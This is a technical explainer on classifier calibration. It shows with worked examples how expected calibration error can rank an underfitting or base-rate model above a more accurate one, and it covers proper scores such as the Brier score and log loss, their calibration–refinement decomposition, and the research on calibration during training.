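# Why a low calibration error can hide underfitting: reading calibration together with accuracy

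## What calibration error measures and what it leaves out

A probabilistic classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes and gives each class a probability. For a photograph, it might return cat 0.78, dog 0.12, toad 0.10. Most classifiers today are neural networks. During training, an algorithm adjusts a network's many internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of labelled examples. Developers then run the network on test data, which are examples not used in training. A language model that answers questions also counts as a classifier if it gives a probability with each answer and someone can mark the answer right or wrong.

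Accuracy is the share of items in a test set for which the model's top answer, the class with the highest probability, is correct. Confidence is the probability the model gives to its top answer on a single item, such as 0.78 for the photograph.

Calibration is agreement between the two. The idea comes from weather forecasting: if a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on many different days, it should rain on about 70% of them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition for classifiers as

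P(top answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a model is well calibrated, 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with 0.8 confidence should be right. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when its confidence is lower. In the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) ranks overconfidence as the worse fault because it creates a false sense of security, and adds that one model can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

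The condition puts no floor under p. A model that gives 0.6 to every top answer and is right 60% of the time meets it in full, even if a better model could have reached 90% on the same items. A model in that position may be underfitting, which means failing to learn structure that the data contain and that a comparable model does learn. The sign of underfitting is high error on training and test data alike. (Overfitting looks different: low error on the training data, much higher error on the test data.)

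### From the definition to a number

Nobody can check the condition directly, because a finite test set may hold only one item with a confidence of exactly 0.8137. The usual way round this is to group items of similar confidence into bins and compare averages. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here N is the number of test items, and Bₘ is the m-th bin, for instance all items with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9. |Bₘ| is the number of items in that bin, acc(Bₘ) is the share the model got right, and conf(Bₘ) is their mean confidence. The vertical bars around the difference take its absolute value, so the best possible score is zero. The factor |Bₘ| / N gives more weight to bins with more items.

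Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through an example with nine images and five bins of equal width. Two images have confidences of 0.58 (right) and 0.51 (wrong), so their bin has an accuracy of 0.5, a mean confidence of 0.545 and a gap of 0.045. Four images have confidences between 0.6 and 0.8. Three of them are right and their mean confidence is 0.6875, so the model is underconfident by 0.0625. The last three have confidences above 0.8. Two of them are right and their mean confidence is 0.867, a gap of 0.20. Weighting the gaps by 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9 gives an ECE of 0.104, which means the probabilities are off by about ten percentage points on average.

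With more than two classes, this version of ECE uses only the top probability. Pavlovic imagines two models for a self-driving car that put the same confidence on "no creature" but divide the remainder differently between "person" and "animal". Their ECE contributions are identical, though the car might well need to behave differently. Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem because the second probability is one minus the first.

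### A model that has learned more and a model that has learned less

Suppose two models answer 1,000 yes-or-no items, half of which have the answer "yes". Model A gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 on 500 items and 0.05 on the other 500, and its top answer is right on 88% of each group. Model B gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 on 500 items and 0.40 on the rest, and its top answer is right on 60% of each group. If both models trained on the same data and B does no better on its training items than on these, then B is underfitting, because A's higher accuracy shows that the data contain structure B has missed.

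| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.60 or 0.40 |
| Right answers per group of 500 | 440 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 60% |
| Confidence on every item | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| ECE | 0.07 | 0 |

An output of 0.05 for "yes" is an output of 0.95 for "no", so A's confidence is 0.95 on all 1,000 items and they all fall in one bin. The gap between accuracy and confidence in that bin is |0.88 − 0.95| = 0.07. For B it is |0.60 − 0.60| = 0. Binning by the probability of "yes" instead gives two bins per model but the same results. For example, 12% of the items where A outputs 0.05 are actually "yes", which is again a gap of 0.07.

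ECE ranks B first with a perfect score of 0, even though B's accuracy is only 10 points above the 50% expected from random guessing, while A's is 38 points above it. Summarising the gaps differently does not change this ranking, because B has no gaps. The maximum calibration error, which takes the largest gap instead of the average and is meant for high-risk uses, is also 0.07 for A and 0 for B.

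B's perfect score reflects a real advantage. Someone who takes A's 0.95 at face value expects 50 mistakes in 1,000 answers but gets 120, while someone who relies on B expects 400 and gets 400. B's probabilities are therefore safer to use in later calculations, such as whether a second opinion is worth its price. But B's user also has 280 more wrong answers to deal with, and ECE does not measure that difference.

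Expected calibration error (ECE) uses accuracy only through its difference from confidence, so it doesn't show how accurate a model is. If a model is overconfident in every bin, as neural networks commonly are, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. That difference shrinks when the model gets more answers right or becomes less confident. It also shrinks when both accuracy and confidence fall, provided confidence falls by more. For example, if a change in training lowered model A's accuracy from 88% to 80% and its mean confidence from 0.95 to 0.82, ECE would improve from 0.07 to 0.02 even though the model made 80 more mistakes per 1,000 items.

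*Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) states, "A large ECE is always bad, but a zero ECE is not necessarily good." In the extreme case, a base-rate predictor ignores its input, always outputs the overall class frequencies, and has an ECE of zero.

### The same pattern in real models

A and B are exaggerated examples, but the contrast between them appeared early in the study of neural networks. Guo and colleagues compared two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was a five-layer LeNet, a design from the 1990s, and its average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The second, a 110-layer ResNet, was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that later architectures only partly corrected this overconfidence.

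Some recent language models also resemble model A. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six recent models to answer questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and to report their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The models used very few of the 101 values. GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42% of items and was right on 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of items and was right on 79% of those. The table shows averages over the three question sets.

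| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Most frequent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 0.08 | 95 |
| Qwen3-235B | 79% | 0.13 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 0.15 | 100 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 76% | 0.11 | 90 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 72% | 0.13 | 90 |
| Qwen3-30B | 68% | 0.17 | 100 |

Accuracy and ECE mostly agree here. The most accurate model has the lowest ECE and the least accurate has the highest, but the two measures conflict in the middle of the table. LLaMA-4-Maverick has a lower ECE than both Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.1 Pro but is less accurate than either, and LLaMA-4-Scout has a lower ECE than Gemini despite being six points less accurate. The margins are small, but anyone choosing among these four models by ECE alone would pick the third most accurate. This is partly because the LLaMA models tend to report a confidence of 90, while Gemini tends to report 100, as the last column shows.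 The lower number narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy without making any more answers correct.

### Bins are a separate problem

A better-known fault of binned ECE is that it estimates the true calibration error badly. Regrouping Pavlovic's nine images into ten bins instead of five raises their ECE from 0.10 to 0.18, or to 0.24 if the image at exactly 0.70 goes into the upper of its two possible bins. Chance alone can also produce gaps between confidence and accuracy in small bins. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfectly calibrated model on samples of 200 items, and its binned ECE was systematically large. Binned ECE can also be too low, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel, as Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*.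 If half the items in a bin have confidence 0.82 and are right 90% of the time, and the other half have 0.88 and are right 80% of the time, the bin shows no gap. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with bins that hold equal numbers of items. In tests by Berta and colleagues on two-class problems with a known true error, most estimators that reuse the evaluation data were too high on 69 to 98% of draws, compared with 13 to 34% for their own cross-validated versions. Even a perfect estimator would rank model B ahead of model A, because B's true calibration error is exactly 0 and A's is 0.07. On a fresh sample of 1,000 items, chance would give B a measured ECE of about 0.01, far too little to change the order. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) propose a measure that uses no bins and prove that its expected value is zero exactly when a model is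 perfectly calibrated, so B would get the best possible score on that measure too.

### What did the low number cost?

Checking accuracy alongside ECE exposes model B, but it does not catch every problem. *JUCAL* (2026) describes a deliberately absurd procedure that replaces the confidence on every item with the model's overall accuracy. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.99 on 500 easy items and gets 495 right, and a confidence of 0.77 on 500 hard items and gets 385 right. Its accuracy is 88% and its ECE is zero. Replacing every confidence with 0.88 leaves both unchanged, but the user can no longer tell which half of the answers to double-check.

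A change that lowers ECE can therefore also reduce accuracy, as in the move from A to B, or remove the distinction between safe and doubtful items. It can also do neither. For example, changing A's 0.95 to 0.88 and its 0.05 to 0.12 brings its ECE to zero and leaves every answer the same. ECE alone cannot distinguish these cases. That requires a measure that also penalizes lost information, such as a proper scoring rule.

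## How a proper score separates calibration from information

A scoring rule takes the stated probability and the actual outcome of a single item and returns a number. The model's score is the average of these numbers over a test set. ECE, by contrast, has to be computed from groups of items, because a single item has no frequency to compare its probability with. Lower scores are better here, though some authors use the opposite convention.

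A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who knows the true probability gets the best expected score by stating it, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse expected score. Some plausible rules are not proper, such as scoring a forecast by the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), where lower is better. If the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.42, but stating 1 gives 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Squaring the difference removes that incentive, because the expected score is then 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.22 for stating 0.6 and 0.30 for stating 1.

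The mean squared difference is the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and comes from weather forecasting. If the model gives "yes" a probability p on a yes-or-no item, the squared difference is (1 − p)² when the answer is "yes" and p² when it is "no". The usual version for more classes sums the squared differences over all classes, which doubles the score for a two-class problem. The examples below use one probability per yes-or-no item.

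Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. The Brier score of one item never exceeds 1, whereas log loss is 3.0 if the true answer had a probability of 0.05, 6.9 if it had 0.001, and infinite if it had 0. Accuracy is also a proper score, as Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, but it is not strictly proper, because a right answer scores the same at a probability of 0.51 as at 0.99.

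Model A has a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 88%. Each right answer has a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025 and each wrong one has 0.95² = 0.9025, so its Brier score is 0.88 × 0.0025 + 0.12 × 0.9025 = 0.1105. Model B's confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The log losses are about 0.405 for A and 0.673 for B. A is much better than B on both scores, but ECE ranks them in the opposite order.

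### Splitting the loss

Some of A's loss comes from its overconfidence, and the rest comes from items it cannot tell apart. To separate the two, take all the items to which a model gives the same probability p of "yes", and let c be the share of them for which the answer really is "yes". A share c of these items costs (1 − p)² each and the remaining 1 − c cost p² each. Multiplying out and regrouping gives

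c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p² = (p − c)² + c(1 − c).

Averaging both sides over all the test items gives

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of c(1 − c).

The average of (p − c)² is the calibration error, the squared gap between the predicted probability p and the fraction c of items in the group that were "yes". The average of c(1 − c) is the refinement error. It is zero if every group contains only "yes" items or only "no" items, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 if every group is an even mixture. Because p does not appear in it, refinement error depends on how the model sorts the items into groups, not on the probability it assigns to each group.

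The same argument works for any proper score. Write s(p, c) for the average cost of stating p when the true frequency is c. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, defines two quantities from it:

- the entropy e(c) = s(c, c), which is the cost that remains even if the forecaster states the true frequency
- the divergence d(p, c) = s(p, c) − s(c, c), which is the extra cost of stating p instead.

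If the score is proper, the divergence is never negative. The average loss within a group is s(p, c), which by definition equals d(p, c) + e(c), so averaging over groups gives

expected loss = average of d(p, c) + average of e(c) = calibration error + refinement error.

For the Brier score, d is the squared distance (p − c)² and e is c(1 − c). For log loss, d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and e is the Shannon entropy.

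Refinement error splits once more. Let b be the base rate, the share of "yes" in the whole test set, and imagine someone who states b for every item. That person's average cost within a group is s(b, c) = d(b, c) + e(c). Over the whole test set the cost comes to e(b), because s(b, c) changes in a straight line as c changes and the average of c is b. Rearranging gives

average of e(c) = e(b) − average of d(b, c),

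or refinement error = uncertainty − sharpness. Uncertainty, e(b), depends only on the test set. Sharpness measures how far the frequencies in the model's groups spread out around the base rate, and for the Brier score it is simply their variance. On a fixed test set, a fall in refinement error and an equal rise in sharpness are the same event.

Sanders published the two-part split of the Brier score in 1963, and Murphy published the three-part split in 1973. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, proved a two-part split for any proper score on yes-or-no events. Bröcker later proved it for any finite number of classes. Meteorologists usually call the calibration term "reliability" and sharpness "resolution".

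### What ECE leaves out

The table applies the split to A, B, a version of A that outputs 0.88 and 0.12 instead of 0.95 and 0.05, and a base-rate predictor that always outputs 0.50. Uncertainty is 0.25 in every column because half the answers are "yes".

| | Model A | A recalibrated | Model B | Base-rate predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.1105 | 0.1056 | 0.2400 | 0.2500 |
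| Calibration error (Brier) | 0.0049 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refinement error (Brier) | 0.1056 | 0.1056 | 0.2400 | 0.2500 |
| Sharpness (Brier) | 0.1444 | 0.1444 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| Log loss | 0.405 | 0.367 | 0.673 | 0.693 |

The stated 0.95, the observed 0.88 and the base rate of 0.50 for A's "yes" group can be pictured as three points on a line. Calibration error is the squared distance between 0.95 and 0.88, and sharpness is the squared distance between 0.88 and 0.50. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2026) similarly expresses Murphy's split as the distance from a predictor to its calibrated version and the distance from that version to a constant prediction.

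ECE averages the absolute gap |p − c|, while the Brier score's calibration error averages the squared gap (p − c)². A's ECE is 0.07, and its Brier calibration error is 0.07² = 0.0049. ECE does not measure refinement error, which makes up 96% of A's Brier score and all of B's. Overconfidence accounts for about 9% of A's log loss, compared with 4% of its Brier score.

ECE is not the calibration part of another proper loss, either. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) prove that, among calibration errors that raise each gap to a whole-number power, only the squared version comes out of a decomposition like the one above. Their proof covers Bregman divergences, a broad class of losses that includes squared error and log loss. So nobody could add a matching refinement figure to an ordinary ECE and get a sensible total.

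Prati and Johari (2026) note in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that the Brier score and log loss assess calibration and resolution together. People often treat the Brier score as a calibration measure, but a low score alone is weak evidence that a model's probabilities can be taken at face value. A's Brier score is less than half of B's, even though A is worse calibrated.

Proper scores also penalize the *JUCAL* procedure, which gives every item the same confidence. If the yes-or-no question is whether the top answer is right, the classifier in that example starts with a refinement error of 0.0935, the average of 0.99 × 0.01 and 0.77 × 0.23. Once every confidence is 0.88, the refinement error is 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1056, so the Brier score gets worse by 0.0121.

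Chidambaram and Ge tried this replacement on a widely used image classifier. They set the constant using 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested on 40,000 others. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002 and accuracy stayed at 85.1%, but the Brier score rose from 0.227 to 0.275 and log loss from 0.65 to 1.45. Some of that rise came from spreading the leftover probability evenly over the other 999 classes.

Scoring whether the top answer is right needs care, because the model's own answers then determine the outcomes. A and B keep their Brier scores here, but each has only one confidence value, so both have zero sharpness. The "uncertainty" term becomes 0.1056 for A and 0.24 for B, so it no longer describes the test set. With many classes, even the total Brier score can mislead. Chidambaram and Ge construct a predictor that always picks a wrong class, with confidence barely above an even share. With 1,000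 classes, its confidence is about 0.001, so its Brier score for correctness is about 0.000001, which is close to perfect, but its full Brier score over all the classes is about 1, which is terrible.

### The base-rate predictor as the limiting case

Pavlovic gives an example of a model that has learned nothing about its inputs. The dataset has seven cats, two dogs and a toad, and the model answers "cat" every time with a confidence of 0.7. It is right seven times out of ten, so its ECE is zero.

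On the question "is it a cat?", this model has a calibration error of zero and a sharpness of zero in the decomposition, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A second model recognises five of the cats with certainty and gives each of the other five animals a 0.4 chance of being a cat, which is correct because two of the five are cats. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is 0.12.

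No fully calibrated model can have a higher expected loss than the base-rate predictor. Chidambaram and Ge state this as a proposition for any loss in the Bregman class, and it follows from the three-part split. A fully calibrated model has no calibration error, so its expected loss is uncertainty minus sharpness. Sharpness cannot be negative, and the base-rate predictor has none. On yes-or-no questions, the base-rate predictor therefore has the highest expected loss of all models with zero ECE, and ECE cannot distinguish it from the best of them.

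With more than two classes, "fully calibrated" is a stronger condition than zero ECE because every class probability has to match its frequency. A model that always states cat 0.7, dog 0.2, toad 0.1 is fully calibrated if those are the class frequencies, and its three-class Brier score is 0.46. A model that always states cat 0.7, dog 0.15, toad 0.15 still has zero ECE, but its Brier score is 0.465. Uncalibrated models can do far worse. On the yes-or-no question of whether the answer is cat, always stating 0.99 would give a Brier score of 0.294, compared with 0.21 for always stating the base rate of 0.7.

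Uncertainty is therefore a baseline for any test set. A model with a higher loss than this does worse than always predicting the class frequencies. For A and B, the baseline is a Brier score of 0.25. B's score is 4% of the way from there to a perfect score, and A's is 56%.

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) conclude that a forecaster, human or mechanical, can always make the calibration score arbitrarily small, so a small score is no evidence of expertise. They recommend testing forecasters by the Brier score instead.

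### Comparing forecasters

DeGroot and Fienberg asked how to choose between two weather forecasters. They observed that a forecaster who states the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated "but clearly useless". They used refinement to rank calibrated forecasters without having to pick a particular score. Forecaster 1 is at least as refined as forecaster 2 if someone with only forecaster 1's predictions and a randomising device could produce calibrated predictions with the same distribution as forecaster 2's.

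A coin that lands heads 63% of the time can turn the recalibrated A's predictions into the recalibrated B's. When A states 0.88, the new prediction is 0.60 on heads and 0.40 on tails. When A states 0.12, it is 0.40 on heads and 0.60 on tails. Of the items that receive 0.60, the share that are really "yes" is 0.63 × 0.88 + 0.37 × 0.12, or about 0.60. The new predictions have the same calibration, accuracy and expected score as B's. No coin can turn B's predictions into A's, so A is more refined than B. DeGroot and Fienberg show that the more refined of two calibrated forecasters has the better score under every strictly proper rule. The least refined calibrated forecaster always states the base rate, and the most refined states only 0 or 1 and is always right.

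Suppose it rains on half of all days and we average the forecasts of the perfect forecaster and the base-rate forecaster. The averaged forecast is 0.75 before every rainy day and 0.25 before every dry one. Its ECE is high, at 0.25, but its refinement error is zero. Its Brier score is 0.0625, a quarter of the base-rate forecaster's.

Many pairs of forecasters are not comparable in this way, because neither could imitate the other. A scoring rule still ranks them, but Bröcker warns that the order may then depend on the rule. Miscalibration can also change the order. If A gave the same answers but stated 0.999 instead of 0.95, its Brier score would be 0.120, still half of B's, but its log loss would be 0.83, worse than B's. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) make the general point about current models for tabular data in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*. Every strictly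 proper rule favours the true distribution, they note, but the rules penalise errors differently and can rank imperfect models differently. In this example, A still has the lower refinement error under both rules, so reporting calibration and refinement errors separately would explain the disagreement.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, turned the idea into a rule for forecasts of quantities such as wind speed: maximise sharpness subject to calibration. They motivate it with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. Each round has its own mean, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is drawn from a normal distribution around that mean, also with variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows the round's mean and states the right distribution. The "climatological" forecaster, the equivalent of the base-rate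 predictor for a continuous quantity, ignores the round's mean and always states a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is correct over the long run. A standard check tests whether the positions of the outcomes within the stated distributions are evenly spread. Both forecasters pass, and so do two others with deliberate biases.

Gneiting and colleagues use "sharpness" for the concentration of the forecasts alone, regardless of outcomes, so changing A's 0.95 to 0.88 makes A less sharp by their definition. Sharpness in the decomposition depends on the observed frequencies, so it stays at 0.1444. Their rule also needs some interpretation for models that are only roughly calibrated. Applied strictly, it would exclude A for its gap of 0.07 and select B. Recalibrating both models first avoids this, and the rule then selects A by a wide margin.

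### Refinement error as the loss after recalibration

Recalibration uses held-out data to adjust a trained model's probabilities without retraining the model. DeGroot and Fienberg already noted that someone who knows no meteorology but has a forecaster's track record can replace each stated probability p with c, the frequency with which the event occurred when the forecaster said p. This reduces the calibration error to zero and leaves the refinement term unchanged, so this person outscores the forecaster unless the forecaster was calibrated to begin with.

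Berta and colleagues prove a general version for any proper loss and any number of classes. Let f be the model, let g be any function that turns one set of stated probabilities into another, and let Risk be the expected loss. Then

refinement error of f = minimum over all g of Risk(g applied to f).

Refinement error is the lowest loss that any recalibration could reach, and calibration error is the model's current loss minus that minimum. Of the other two parts of the split, uncertainty is the lowest loss of any constant prediction, and sharpness is uncertainty minus refinement error.

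*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) contains a short proof. If we apply g but keep the items in the original model's groups, with observed frequencies c, the expected loss becomes the average of d(g(p), c) plus the average of e(c). The entropy part, e(c), does not depend on g. The divergence part, d(g(p), c), is never negative, and it is zero when g(p) = c. This also explains why the Brier score rises in the *JUCAL* example, where g sends both 0.99 and 0.77 to 0.88. Each group's new value is 0.11 away from its frequency, and 0.11² is 0.0121, exactly the rise in the score.

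The original formula for refinement error is hard to use because it requires the true frequency c for every probability the model outputs, and estimating those frequencies runs into the same binning problems as ECE. With the theorem, we can instead fit a recalibration function and use the remaining loss as an estimate of the refinement error. The amount by which recalibration reduces the loss is the estimated calibration error.

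For neural networks, Berta and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one fitted number and leaves its top answers unchanged. For a yes-or-no model, the raw score is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Dividing A's log-odds by about 1.48 turns 0.95 into 0.88 and 0.05 into 0.12, which removes all of A's ECE and lowers its log loss from 0.405 to 0.367. For B the best divisor is 1, so its log loss stays at 0.673. No function of B's outputs can improve B, which would have to learn to tell more of the items apart.

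The estimate has a bias that depends on the choice of g. If g could be any function and every test item had a different stated probability, g could map each probability to the correct answer, and the estimated refinement error would be zero. A very restricted g leaves some miscalibration in place, which the estimate counts as refinement error. Berta and colleagues show that temperature scaling finds the ideal g in a simple setting with two equally common classes and normally distributed inputs. For other yes-or-no models, they suggest isotonic regression, which allows any non-decreasing function, so it corrects more kinds of miscalibration but is more likely to overfit. They use the estimates to decide when to stop training.

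## Why a model that has learned little is often well calibrated

Model B was invented, but ordinary training produces models like it. Early in training, a neural network often has a high error rate and a low ECE, even though nobody has recalibrated it. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, traced this to the relation between a network's behaviour on training data and on test data. They began with an inequality:

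test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|.

This is plain arithmetic and holds for any model. It becomes useful because of two regularities that they observed in networks trained with log loss, also called cross-entropy:

- Training ECE is close to zero, even while the network still gets many training examples wrong.
- The difference between test ECE and training ECE is no larger than the generalization gap, which is the difference between test error and training error.

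If both hold, test ECE is at most about as large as the generalization gap. This limit depends on the difference between training and test error, not on how high either one is. A network that is wrong on 40% of its training images and 41% of its test images should have a test ECE of about 0.01 or less. For a network that is wrong on 1% and 12%, the limit is about 0.11. Model B has the same error on training and test items, so its limit is zero. If model A fits its training set perfectly, its gap is 12 points, and its ECE of 0.07 is within the limit.

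### Why networks are calibrated on their training data

A network that is miscalibrated on its training data can easily lower its loss. If model A's figures came from training items, shrinking the weights in its last layer would give the same benefit as temperature scaling, without the model learning anything new about the items. Model B could not lower its loss this way.

The derivative of log loss shows the same thing. For a single item, its derivative with respect to the model's raw score is p − y, where p is the predicted probability of "yes" and y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". So a "yes" item pushes the score up with strength 1 − p, and a "no" item pushes it down with strength p. In model A's group of 500 items at 0.95, the 440 "yes" items push up with total strength 22, and the 60 "no" items push down with total strength 57. The probability therefore falls until it reaches 0.88, where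 both totals are 52.8. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (Futami and Nitanda, 2025) uses these derivatives to bound calibration error on the training data.

The balance doesn't require a good model. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove that a model is nearly calibrated exactly when no gentle adjustment of its outputs would reduce its loss by much, however far it is from the best possible model. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, which uses no bins. It is the largest average of (y − p) × h(p) that any function h can reach if h stays between −1 and 1 and never changes faster than p. If s is that error and g is the largest fall in the Brier score that a gentle adjustment can achieve, then

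s² ≤ g ≤ 2s.

For model A, s is 0.0315 and g is 0.0049, which lies between 0.001 and 0.063. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the result to more than two classes.

Błasiok and colleagues also show that minimising log loss is not enough for good calibration if the model is too rigid to make the adjustment. In their example, half the items are "no", with an input x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are "yes", with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of "yes" is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these three steps. Working out the best curve gives an accuracy of 75% and an ECE of about 0.12. Always answering 0.5 gives an accuracy of 50% and an ECE of zero, so in this case learning makes calibration worse. Deep networks are flexible enough to avoid most of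 this problem.

### The car-and-truck experiment

Carrell and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-5m, a set of about six million small synthetic images. A generative model trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs produced the images, and a large classifier labelled them. The researchers used only the cars and trucks. Some networks trained on the same 10,000 images for 100 rounds, while others trained on 10,000 new images each round and so could not benefit from memorising them. The architectures included ResNet, DenseNet, AlexNet, MLP-Mixer, plain convolutional networks and the Vision Transformer, all without pretraining.

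A small Vision Transformer trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 images went through both conditions in a single run. In the first 1,000 batches (small groups of images, each followed by one weight update), training and test ECE were both below 0.05 while test error was above 20%. Test ECE fell until about batch 608 and then began to rise, although test error kept falling. By batch 992, the network gave most of its answers a confidence of 0.9 or more. By batch 4,032, its training error and training ECE were approaching zero, and its test ECE had risen almost as high as its test error.

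When trained on fresh images, the same kind of network kept its test ECE at or below 0.05 over a wide range of test errors, so ECE was almost no help in judging how much that network had learned. Among eight networks trained to the end on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images, test ECE rose almost in a straight line with test error. ECE can therefore be a decent guide to accuracy when comparing only networks fully trained on small datasets, but it fails once the comparison includes a network that has not fitted its training set.

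The calibration gap stayed below the generalization gap throughout training for every architecture, and a ten-class version with 25,000 images showed the same trends.

### What happens when a network fits everything

Once a network gets every training example right, it has no mistakes left for higher confidence to make worse. Raising its confidence on any training example then lowers the loss, so its confidence drifts towards 1, on test images too. A network with a confidence of 1 on every test image has an ECE of 1 minus its accuracy, which is its error rate. If model A's confidence were 0.999 instead of 0.95, its ECE would be 0.119, just under its error rate of 0.12. Carrell and colleagues note that real runs stop short of this limit, partly because training time is finite.

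The same reasoning roughly explains the second regularity. A network that is calibrated on its training data has a mean confidence equal to its training accuracy. If it is just as confident on new images but right less often, its mean confidence exceeds its test accuracy by the generalization gap. In practice, networks tend to be somewhat less confident on new images, which keeps ECE below the gap.

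This also helps explain why researchers found neural networks well calibrated in 2005, badly calibrated in 2017 and mostly well calibrated again in 2021. Błasiok and colleagues point out that the image classifiers from around 2017 memorised small datasets, so a low training loss didn't guarantee a low test loss. Current models train on enormous datasets, and many language models see each example only once, so the two losses nearly coincide. The old LeNet that Guo and colleagues tested also had a low ECE, but its generalization gap was probably small because it was too limited to fit its training images closely.

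Carrell and colleagues list more data, heavier augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and smaller models as ways to reduce the gap and so improve calibration. More data usually reduces test error as well, but a smaller model may increase it.

### Choosing a checkpoint by ECE

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and pick one afterwards. In the Vision Transformer run, picking the checkpoint with the lowest test ECE would mean using one from around batch 608, which got more than 20% of its answers wrong, instead of a later, more accurate one. Berta and colleagues also found that calibration error and refinement error reach their lowest points at different times.

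Fine-tuned language models show a milder version of this pattern. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers and fine-tuned language models with up to eight billion parameters. In the three runs they plotted, ECE reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. The table gives their figures for SciQ, a set of four-choice science questions. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the same confidence for every answer.

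| Model | Checkpoint | Accuracy | ECE | Approximate Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Early | 93.00% | 0.0282 | 0.066 |
| Llama3-8B | Late | 93.40% | 0.0633 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Early | 95.30% | 0.0237 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Late | 96.70% | 0.0314 | 0.033 |

Both models have a lower ECE at the early checkpoint. On 1,000 questions, the later Llama checkpoint gets only four more right than the early one, which could be chance, since final accuracy varied by about half a percentage point between repeated runs. Its ECE is also more than twice as high, so the early checkpoint is a reasonable choice. The later Qwen checkpoint gets 14 more right and its ECE is less than 0.01 higher, so choosing the early Qwen checkpoint for its lower ECE would be a mistake for most purposes.

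Both early checkpoints had already learned most of what they needed for these questions during pretraining, so neither is a weak model. A network trained from scratch starts without that knowledge, and its early checkpoints can be far worse.

Longer training does not always raise ECE. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to predict users' "likes" in Luxembourgish data, which improved both accuracy and calibration. The tuned model reached 75.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.0056. Its mean confidence was 0.78 on right answers and 0.66 on wrong ones, or 0.753 overall, which is very close to its accuracy.

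### Keeping the early probabilities and the later accuracy

Xie and colleagues propose a way to keep training without losing the early model's calibration. They train normally up to a chosen point and freeze a copy of the model. For most of their networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, that point is epoch 60 of 200, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. For language models, it is either the pretrained model itself or a copy after 5 to 15 fine-tuning steps. Training then minimises the usual log loss plus two penalties:

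- The first grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy.
- The second compares them with probabilities based on the frozen copy's internal features. For each class, the method averages the features of its training examples, giving more weight to examples whose true class had a high probability. A new set of class probabilities then follows from how closely each example resembles these averages.

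Both penalties stop the model from making nearly certain predictions on examples where the frozen copy's predictions were uncertain. The table compares ordinary training with this method.

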